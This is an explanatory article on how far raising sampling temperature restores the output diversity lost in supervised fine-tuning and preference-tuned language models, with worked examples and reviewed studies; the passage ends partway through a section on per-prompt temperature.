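# How much diversity raising sampling temperature restores in preference-tuned language models

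## Temperature, preference tuning and what it means to restore diversity

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time. Users who want more variety usually raise a setting called the sampling temperature.

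Temperature (T) is the number by which the software divides the scores before softmax. If p(x) is the model's original probability for token x, the new probability is

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In effect the formula raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose a model gives one word 90% and another 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, the odds become 3 to 1, and the 90/10 choice turns into 75/25. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1 and the second word almost disappears.

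At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the top token takes all the probability, and the output is the same every time. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that as T grows without limit, the distribution approaches a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. Raising T narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, but their ranking stays the same at every finite temperature.

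### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on a page of homework. Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers.

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would pick. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the SFT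 model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Its effect on variety depends on how the preferred and rejected responses differ. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes using DPO to increase variety by making the preferred response a set of differently worded answers and the rejected response a repetitive set. Ordinary preference data don't reward variety in this way, because each comparison is between single answers.

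Models that have gone through these stages give more similar answers to the same prompt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint for each training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance in meaning between answers, where 0 means no difference. The base model scored 0.32, while the two finished models, Instruct and Think, scored 0.11 and 0.12.

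Preference tuning caused only part of that loss. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO another 23%, and a final round of reinforcement learning 5%. That final round used answers a program can check, so it isn't strictly preference tuning. In the Think line, where the SFT examples came from only two teacher models, SFT removed 62% and DPO 4%. An experiment that compares a base model with a finished chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages, and a temperature that closes the gap would also be compensating for diversity lost in SFT.

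Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing how one samples from the finished model. Their evidence is narrower than that claim. On the tuned models, they tried switching off the written reasoning that comes before an answer, and diversity did not recover. They sampled all models at T = 0.6 and compared temperatures only for the base model, where lowering T from 1.0 to 0.6 and changing the rule for discarding unlikely tokens reduced diversity by 11%. Their results therefore don't show how diverse the tuned models' output would be at a higher temperature such as T = 1.5.

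### What counts as diversity

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. The 90/10 choice above has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the 75/25 choice 0.81, and an even split 1. Researchers can compute entropy for the next token or estimate it for whole outputs. Either way, it depends only on the probabilities, so five paraphrases of one idea have the same entropy as five different ideas with the same probabilities.

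Other measures are computed from the finished texts. Distinct n-grams is the number of different word sequences of length n in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of such sequences. Distinct-1 is the version for single words. Longer texts repeat more, so some researchers correct for length. Self-BLEU is the average overlap between each output and all the other outputs for the same prompt, measured with BLEU, a standard score for word-sequence overlap. High overlap means low diversity, so *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) reports one minus Self-BLEU. Both measure lexical diversity, or difference in wording.

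Researchers usually measure semantic diversity, or difference in content, by embedding distance. A second neural network maps each output to a vector, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, averaged over all pairs. The Olmo figures above are of this kind. Two other methods are closer to what people mean by a different answer. A human or model judge can group outputs that make the same point, and the number of groups is then the measure of diversity. For code, researchers can run the programs on the same inputs and count those with identical results as one program, even if their text differs.

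These measures can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories used more varied words than the base model's but were more similar in meaning. Length-corrected distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Lexical measures can also disagree with each other. In *TokenRatio* (2026), which compares training methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the SFT model had high entropy and low Self-BLEU, both signs of variety, but a smaller share of distinct words than the paper's own preference-tuned model.

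Nonsense scores well on many diversity measures. Verine and colleagues point out that text close to random can score high on measures of entropy or vocabulary. Because raising the temperature makes text more random, diversity results at higher temperatures need to be accompanied by validity, the share of outputs that are usable answers to the prompt. Some measures include quality in the diversity score itself.

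Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Per-prompt diversity is scored on several outputs for the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Across-prompt diversity is scored on a collection of outputs, one from each of many prompts. A model with one fixed, sensible answer to each of 500 questions would have no per-prompt diversity but could have plenty across prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both, using 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts, sampled at T = 1 from versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. By distinct n-grams and embedding distance, the RLHF model was far less diverse than the SFT model per prompt, but only slightly less diverse across prompts. They saw no meaningful difference on a third measure, which checks whether outputs contradict one another. They also saw no meaningful difference in early trials on general instructions, which they attributed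 to the measures being designed for short texts. A higher temperature is supposed to repair mainly the per-prompt loss.

### Three meanings of "restore"

The claim that temperature restores diversity may mean one of three things. In an entropy match, the tuned model, sampled at a higher temperature, reaches the base model's entropy. In a score match, its outputs reach the base model's score on some measure of the texts. In a distribution match, it gives the same outputs as the base model with the same frequencies. A distribution match is much stricter and implies the other two, but they don't imply it, as a toy case shows.

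Suppose the prompt asks for a pet, and only three answers are possible. Tuning has made "cat" the standard answer and "dog" a rare one:

| Answer | Base model, T = 1 | Tuned model, T = 1 | Tuned model, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| cat | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| parrot | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 0.86 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Chance that two answers differ | 54% | 35% | 54% |

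At T = 2, the tuned model has exactly the same entropy as the base model, and two sampled answers differ equally often in both. But the tuned model answers "dog" only 10% of the time, while the base model does so 60% of the time. Raising the temperature further moves the probability of each of the three answers towards one third and never makes "dog" more likely than the others, because temperature doesn't change how the answers rank.

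Matching the entropy does not guarantee matching the score either. If the tuned model's three answers were "a cat", "cat" and "one cat", the same percentages would still give 1.30 bits, even though all three answers name the same animal.

Verine and colleagues make a related distinction using precision and recall, two terms from the evaluation of image generators. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall is the share of that distribution that the outputs cover. Raising the temperature increases a model's entropy but does not always increase its recall. Their reference is real text rather than a base model's output, but with either reference, outputs can become more varied without covering more of it.

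Which meaning of restoring diversity matters depends on the task. For someone who wants ten story ideas, matching the base model's score for content diversity is enough, provided the ideas are good. They don't need to be the same ideas the base model would have produced. But someone simulating die rolls needs each number to come up with the right frequency.

### The forum debate of 2022 and 2023

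*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early test of whether raising the temperature could undo the effects of tuning. It used "mode collapse" to mean a drastic bias towards particular completions, and compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly gave near-identical replies saying that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, leaning slightly towards 42, while the tuned model heavily favoured 97.

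Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the samples quickly degenerated into word salad, though they followed the same template until a junk token derailed them. The formula partly explains this. With only one competing token, a token with 99% probability at T = 1 keeps 96% at T = 1.4 and 92% at T = 1.9, but in a full vocabulary thousands of poor tokens gain probability at the same time. Conjecture also tried editing an answer halfway through and regenerating the rest at T = 0. The text often returned to almost the same last sentence, which the post's author had not seen in the base model even at low temperatures.

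These results came from a handful of prompts on one model, and some were less stark than they looked. A reader who reran the question about bugs found that a plain "yes" had about half of the probability.

The larger correction was to the cause, which the post had originally said was RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters soon found OpenAI documentation that described supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so RLHF may have influenced them indirectly, but outsiders could not check this.

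A 2023 forum reply went further and disputed that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does. It reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not collapse onto 97 in the same random-number test. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy. The main objection was to using token entropy as the measure of collapse. In an anecdote from OpenAI, a model over-optimized for positive sentiment ended every story at a wedding party, and such a model could have ordinary entropy at each token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later separated diversity in token predictions from diversity in finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. For finished outputs, the controlled comparison by Kirk and colleagues shows that RLHF reduces diversity below the SFT level, at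 least for summaries. The Olmo results show that SFT can also reduce diversity a great deal. The reply was therefore right that RLHF is not the only cause of collapse, but its entropy data were too limited to rule RLHF out as a cause.

One commenter suggested that much of what the post described could arise if fine-tuning scaled up all the scores, pushing the model towards the answer it would give at T = 0. If fine-tuning did only that, dividing the scores by the right T would restore the base model's probabilities. Two of the post's observations suggest it did more. First, the tuned model's ranking of the random numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, and rescaling can't change a ranking. (davinci was not the direct ancestor of the tuned model, text-davinci-002, but the model that was, code-davinci-002, gave number predictions much like davinci's.) Second, when the prompt imitated a Python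 interpreter, the tuned model's numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's, so tuning had not changed the scores in the same way for every prompt.

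## What preference tuning changes, and why temperature cannot simply reverse it

The standard theory of preference tuning gives the exact condition under which the forum commenter would be right that temperature can undo the training. The theory compares the tuned model with a reference model, the model that preference tuning starts from. The reference model is usually the SFT model, so even a perfect reversal of preference tuning would return the SFT model, not the base model.

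### The ideal result of preference training

RLHF assigns each output y a reward r(y). Training looks for the distribution π over whole outputs that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

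The best π follows from a rearrangement. Putting every term under one sum turns the objective into

−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). It is largest when that divergence is zero, so the ideal tuned model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula by calculus and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. That is true only in a formal sense, since the probability that remains can be minute.

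How minute depends on β and on how far raters agree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked this out for a choice between two answers. They used the Bradley–Terry model, the usual link between rewards and human judgements, in which a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B when exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p). The ideal tuned model, under RLHF or DPO, then gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), with p standing for the share of raters who prefer that answer. In terms of odds:

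tuned odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10, or about a million to one, and the tuned model gives A 99.9999% of the time.

Smaller majorities also grow, so an option that 60% of raters prefer gets 98% of the probability at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues argue that the tuned model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even when raters barely care which, but whether this happens depends on β. If 51% prefer one word, it gets 60% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If raters split exactly evenly, the formula leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

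Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, although removing that term makes the loss worse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that even if several outputs tie, putting all the probability on one of them is still optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore locates the cause in reward maximisation itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. The positions are closer than they sound, because Slocum and colleagues object to using a single constant, β, both to reward entropy and to tie the model to the reference model's preferences. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two separately.

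### Temperature applied to whole outputs

Now suppose one could apply temperature to the finished distribution, raising the probability of each whole output to the power 1/T and renormalising. This is sequence-level temperature, and it gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) exp(r(y)/(βT))

In the example, T = 10 exactly cancels β = 0.1 and returns the million-to-one odds to the raters' 4 to 1. This recovers the raters' preference, not the reference model's behaviour. The reference model gave the two answers equal odds, which only an infinite temperature would restore.

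Raising the temperature also flattens everything the reference model had learned. Suppose the reference model gave a grammatical sentence 1,000 times the probability of a garbled one, and both had the same reward. Tuning would leave that ratio unchanged, but sampling at T = 10 would cut it to 2 to 1. There are far more garbled sentences than grammatical ones, so this flattening alone could ruin the output.

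The problem is clearer when raters prefer the output that is less likely under the reference model. Suppose B is three times as likely as A under the reference model, but 80% of raters still prefer A. After tuning, A is about 350,000 times as likely as B. Raising the temperature to T = 10 reduces that ratio to about 3.6, and T = 100 reduces it to 1.14. As with "dog" in the pet example, no positive temperature makes B more likely than A again. Undoing the training would require dividing each output's probability by exp(r(y)/β), which requires knowing the reward, whereas temperature uses only the tuned model's own probabilities.

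Soft Preference Learning builds sequence-level temperature into training. In its ideal result, the entropy weight divided by β serves as T, and an entropy weight of 1 reproduces the raters' odds, except that the reference model's influence is flattened. Slocum and colleagues got their best results at settings between an entropy weight of 1 and ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that some disagreement among raters is noise, and exaggerating the majority view filters out some of it. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in their training data.

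### The case in which temperature works

Changing the temperature can restore the reference model's distribution only if the tuned distribution is proportional to a power of it. If π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^γ, sampling whole outputs at T = γ gives back π_ref. The tuned distribution has this form only when the reward equals a constant plus a multiple of log π_ref(y). Raters would have to prefer one answer to another only because it was already more likely under the reference model.

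There is some evidence that raters partly do this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and model the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus α log π_ref(y). The tuned model then has

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, such as many possible jokes about coffee, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's raised to the power γ. At best, sampling at T = γ would restore the reference model's proportions among those jokes. Better answers would keep an advantage over worse ones, the same advantage that training would have produced with no typicality bias and a KL weight of α + β.

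To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They found that raters judged the more typical answer more helpful, and estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would make γ equal to 6.7. But they measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the corresponding α is 100 times smaller, and γ is 1.06. The bias looks real, but these estimates don't establish how much sharpening it causes or which temperature would offset it.

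More data would not remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the raters' taste for them.

### Temperature applied token by token

Ordinary sampling software can't apply sequence-level temperature directly, because renormalising would require a sum over every possible output. It flattens each next-token distribution instead:

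p_T(y) = Π_i [ π(y_i | earlier tokens)^(1/T) / Z_i ]

The numerator multiplies out to π(y)^(1/T), as at the sequence level. But Z_i, the sum that makes the probabilities for token i add up to one, depends on the tokens written so far. When T is above 1, Z_i is larger where many tokens share the probability, so the probability of an output that passes through such a point is divided by a larger number.

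Suppose a model writes two-word answers. It starts with "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40% of the time. After "red", it writes "fox" with 90% probability and each of ten misspelt words with 1% probability. After "blue", it always writes "whale".

| Output | T = 1 | Token-level T = 2 | Sequence-level T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | 54% | 27% | 34% |
| blue whale | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| red + a misspelt word (all ten) | 6% | 28% | 36% |

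Token-level temperature has made "blue whale" more likely than "red fox", although the ranking of the tokens is unchanged at every step. It can therefore change the order of whole outputs, but the reversal comes from how the options branch and is unrelated to which output was more likely under the reference model. Sequence-level temperature keeps the order of whole outputs, which Slocum and colleagues count as an important advantage.

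Although sequence-level temperature keeps answers in the same order of probability, it gives the misspelt answers in the example a larger total share. If Z_i did not depend on the preceding tokens, the two kinds of temperature would be identical. The algebra therefore doesn't explain why, in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Soft Preference Learning stayed mostly readable at settings far above those that make token-level samples unreadable. The training data are a more likely explanation. Pairs of readable answers can teach a model to spread its probability more evenly over readable answers without teaching it to misspell.

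### How early tokens commit an output

Once the model in the example has written "red", it cannot produce a whale at any temperature. Longer texts involve many such choices, and the early ones matter most. An opening such as "Sure" or the name of a story's main character narrows what can follow.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 represents the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at T = 1 from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks including exam questions, news writing and stories. The base models' branching factor was typically 2 to 5 times that of the chat models, and at the start of an output it could be ten times as high, for instance 12 against 1.2.

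A choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% has a branching factor of about 1.2, and raising the temperature can't push that above 2. To reach 12, the sampler must give substantial probability to at least ten more tokens, which may or may not be the ones the base model would have used. The published figures leave out the tail of the distribution because Yang and colleagues used top-p truncation at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A higher temperature would bring back many of the discarded tokens.

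The branching factor usually fell as the text grew, even in base models and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. This suggests that conditioning on a growing text narrows the options even without preference tuning. Tuning lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

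Another experiment suggests that a few words account for much of tuning's effect on diversity. Yang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model generate text, but a small chat model supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards. Tuning may thus steer the model toward openings that the base model would also continue in only a few ways. If so, temperature has to change the opening to change the content, and the tuned model's probabilities are most lopsided there.

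SFT accounts for part of this, as it did for the Olmo 3 diversity scores. On story writing with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42% and DPO reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 26%, compared with 15% for SFT.

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the temperature is unlikely to restore diversity without severely degrading quality. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured accuracy on science questions, not diversity. They tested T = 0.6 and T = 1.0, with and without truncation. Between the mildest and harshest settings, accuracy fell by 3% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 19% for its base model, but by 20% for an 8-billion-parameter chat model, so some chat models are sensitive to sampling settings. They also cite a test in which they kept the start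 of a reasoning model's answer, sampled a new ending and saw accuracy drop. But drawing a beginning and then an ending from the same model at the same settings is ordinary sampling in two steps, which should leave average accuracy unchanged. The drop must come from some other feature of the set-up, so it is weak evidence about whether the alternative paths were worse.

### Why lowering temperature helps more than raising it

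At most points in a text, only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable. In their theory of temperature, Verine and colleagues therefore assume that the target, the true distribution of text, gives zero probability to most tokens at each position. A model's softmax never gives any token exactly zero probability, so unacceptable tokens always get some.

Their general theorem shows that at temperature T, precision (the share of outputs that are acceptable) can't exceed the acceptable share of all possible sequences multiplied by exp(ZL/T), where L is the sequence length and Z is the largest gap between two token scores. Recall, or coverage of the target, has the same upper bound up to a constant. As T grows, the exponential falls towards 1, so the bound approaches the acceptable share of sequences, which is tiny. At ordinary temperatures the bound is too high to matter. For example, if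 0.1% of tokens are acceptable at each position and Z is 20, the bound falls below 100% only when T is above 2.9.

Their simplified model tells more about the temperatures people use. It matches the target everywhere except at two positions. At one, a free choice, the target makes K tokens equally likely, but the model neglects some of them. At the other, the model leaks a probability ε onto the V − K unacceptable tokens in a vocabulary of V. The share of outputs that stay acceptable at temperature T is

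(1 − ε)^(1/T) / [ (1 − ε)^(1/T) + (V/K − 1)^(1 − 1/T) ε^(1/T) ]

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 100 of them acceptable, and the leak is 1%. Suppose also that, at the free choice, half of the acceptable tokens get 10% of the probability when they should get 50%.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs | almost 100% | 99% | 94% | 68% | 24% |
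| Neglected half's share at the free choice | 1% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Outputs that are acceptable and use the neglected half | 1% | 10% | 13% | 13% | 6% |

Recall in this model rises and falls with the last row, which peaks at about 14% near T = 1.35. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the neglected tokens, but also towards 99,900 unacceptable tokens, which eventually outweigh them because there are so many. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 almost eliminates this leak but reduces variety. Raising the temperature does more harm in longer texts, which have more positions where probability can leak. With ten such positions, the share of acceptable texts falls from 90% at T = 1 to about 51% at T = 1.2 and 2% at T = 1.5.

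As temperature rises, precision generally falls steadily, while recall commonly improves up to some temperature and then declines to below its value at T = 1. Recall declines this way if the acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, or if the model was already a good fit.

Verine and colleagues checked the assumption by counting the tokens that made up the top 90% of a strong model's probability. These were 0.03% of the vocabulary for competitive programming problems and 3.9% for stories, so stories leave more room to raise the temperature than code does. The estimates depend on the cut-off, and at 99% they rise to 8% for code and 25% for stories.

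They then varied the temperature on real tasks. For programming, they tested tuned Llama 3.1 models between T = 0.2 and T = 2, measuring precision as the share of correct programs and recall as the extra problems solved with 100 attempts. As the temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all before it fell, and the same happened on story writing. They also used a synthetic task that closely resembled the simplified model, where small models wrote multiplications of two-digit numbers. On that task, recall rose noticeably at first but then dropped to zero. Lowering the temperature reduced recall in every task and improved precision in nearly all of them.

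They propose training for coverage first and lowering the temperature afterwards. On stories, one such training method raised the recall of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no change in precision. Preference tuning followed by a high temperature does the reverse, narrowing the model's outputs first and then trying to widen them. However, the theory doesn't fully apply to comparisons with a base model. A base model also produces some junk, so a chat model at high temperature could match it while still producing some.

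### Where the ideal formula may fail

The formula for π* describes perfect training on an accurate reward, and real training may give a different result. Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified model with a fixed list of answers, that two common reinforcement learning methods then converge on a single answer even when several are correct. An answer that gets slightly ahead during training gains further, so the probabilities of the other answers stop reflecting the reference model's proportions, and changing the temperature cannot recover them. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that diversity fell throughout training without the penalty. With the penalty, the model preserved some diversity but scored lower on the training tasks.

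The reward is also an estimate, so in the 80% example, T = 10 would return the reward model's odds, which may differ from the raters' 4 to 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the base model, despite the KL penalty. The Bradley–Terry model also adds error because it can't represent circular preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

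The 80% figure depends on having many judgements of the same pair. If a dataset contains only one judgement for a pair, the winner has 100% support, and the formula gives it infinite odds at any β. In practice, training stops long before the odds become infinite, and what the model learns from other pairs also limits them, so β alone isn't enough to determine how sharp a released model is or which temperature would best offset the sharpening.

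## Tests that match the base model's entropy

If tuning had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, as the forum commenter suggested, the right temperature would restore them. One can test this by raising the tuned model's temperature until its entropy equals the base model's, then comparing the two distributions. For a single choice of token, entropy rises steadily with temperature, so only one temperature gives a match. If the distributions still differ at that temperature, tuning did more than sharpen the probabilities, and no other temperature can reproduce the base model's distribution, because it would have to match the entropy too.

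*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows mathematically that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling gives the one closest to the original. Raising a tuned model's temperature until it matches the base model's entropy therefore keeps it as close as possible to the original tuned model and doesn't specifically move it towards the base model. This gives a reason to expect the two to differ even at the same entropy.

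For whole texts, however, raising the temperature at each token can lower the total entropy. Suppose a model starts with "the" 90% of the time and then picks one of 1,000 equally likely words. The other 10% of the time, it writes the same sentence. Its outputs have an entropy of 9.4 bits at T = 1 but 8.3 bits at T = 2, because the higher temperature makes it write that sentence more often.

### Random numbers from 0 to 10

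In the most direct test, West and Potts (2025, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*) asked models for a random integer between 0 and 10. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three came from the open Tulu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct. They sampled each model until it had given 1,500 valid answers, discarding the small fraction that were invalid.

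The tuned models gave 7 far more often than any other number, as people tend to. Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 most often, but it spread its answers much more evenly.

West and Potts measured the unevenness by chi-squared distance. For each number, they squared the gap between the observed and expected counts and divided it by the expected count, then added up the results. With 1,500 answers and 11 numbers, the expected count is about 136. A fair generator would score about 10 on average, and a model that gave 7 half the time and spread the rest evenly would score about 3,000. The base model scored noticeably higher than a fair generator, and the four tuned models scored roughly ten times as high as the base model or more. The SFT version had the lowest score of the four, but it was still far above the base model's, so SFT had already made the answers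 much less even before preference tuning began. Every 70-billion-parameter model was less even than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

When the researchers asked for ten numbers in one answer, the tuned models looked much better. At 70 billion parameters, the full Tulu model had a chi-squared distance of 18, against 29 for the base model. But the tuned models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. Their lists most often had no repeated number, which a fair generator would produce about once in 650 tries. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, as random lists do. So a model can produce each number with nearly perfect overall frequency and still produce a very different distribution of lists from a random generator.

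### What happened when the entropies matched

In an appendix, West and Potts applied the entropy test to single numbers from the 8-billion-parameter models. They sampled at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and for each tuned model used the lowest temperature at which the next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. All four tuned models were still further from uniform than the base model, although in many cases their entropy was now well above the base model's. West and Potts explain that the extra entropy came from probability moving to tokens that aren't valid answers instead of spreading more evenly across the numbers.

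This can happen because the test measures entropy over the whole vocabulary but chi-squared distance over valid numbers only. A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the base model gives all 11 numbers equal probability, while the tuned model strongly favours 7 and leaves a tiny probability on 1,000 unusable tokens:

| | Base model, T = 1 | Tuned model, T = 1 | Tuned model, T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
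| "7" | 9% | 90% | 56% |
| Each of the other ten numbers | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| All unusable tokens together | 0% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Entropy | 3.5 bits | 0.8 bits | 3.5 bits |

At T = 1.6 the tuned model's entropy matches the base model's, but the number 7 still makes up 63% of the valid answers. Raising the temperature further would continue to make the numbers more equally likely. The number 7 would be only twice as likely as each other number at about T = 6.5, but about 95% of the answers would be unusable.

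The coarse temperature grid doesn't weaken West and Potts's main finding. The tuned models ran at a higher temperature than an exact match to the base model's entropy required, which helps them by spreading probability more evenly across the valid numbers. However, the higher temperature also inflates the probability of invalid tokens.

A more serious limitation is that each answer is essentially one token, so the test can't show what happens when early words steer a long text. But the task also suits temperature unusually well. The target is a uniform distribution, and raising the temperature moves any starting distribution towards that. Also, 7 was already the base model's most likely answer. If software blocked every token except the 11 numbers, a high enough temperature would solve the problem completely. That would not work for a target in which some answers should be more common than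 others, unless the tuned model already ranked them correctly.

### When tuning changes the favourite

Over wider ranges of numbers, tuning often changes the ranking as well. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated exact probabilities from token scores, instead of drawing samples, for 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The study measured each model's total variation distance from uniform, the share of probability that would have to move to make the numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning increased this distance in all 15 pairs. The largest increase was in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from 0.135 to 0.966, where the tuned model gave 17 a probability above 99.9%.

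The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it went from 25 to 14. Some of these changes mean little, because several base models were so close to uniform that their top number was only slightly more likely than the others. But the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gave 17 with a probability of 18%, over five times its probability under a uniform distribution. The tuned version gave it with a probability of 0.04%, and no temperature could make it the most likely number again.

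Some broader changes could come from sharpening alone. The base models returned 1 or 30 about a third as often as the average number in between, and the tuned models almost never returned them, as would be expected from sharpening. The round numbers 10 and 20 together had 1.12 times their fair share in the typical base model but only 0.06 times in the typical tuned model. Sharpening could also explain this drop, because it pushes the probability of every number except the favourite towards zero, and neither 10 nor 20 was the favourite of any base model in the 15 pairs. The range from 1 to 100 gives better evidence of a change in ranking. In that range, 50 was the most common favourite among the base models, leading in 4 of 16, and sharpening would have kept it first in those models. Among the tuned models, the most common favourite was 42, and 50 was not one of the leaders.

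The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the base models' prompts contained two worked examples and the tuned models' prompts contained a chat instruction. "Instruction-tuned" also covers both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. As a remedy, Ansari suggests sampling only from the valid numbers, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The distances above already include that rescaling, so the remedy would guarantee a valid number but leave the same numbers most likely.

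### Why one temperature cannot match every prompt

The temperature needed also varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When the prompt swapped the probabilities, it always answered B. The model ranked the options correctly and got only the proportions wrong, an error that raising the temperature can correct in principle.

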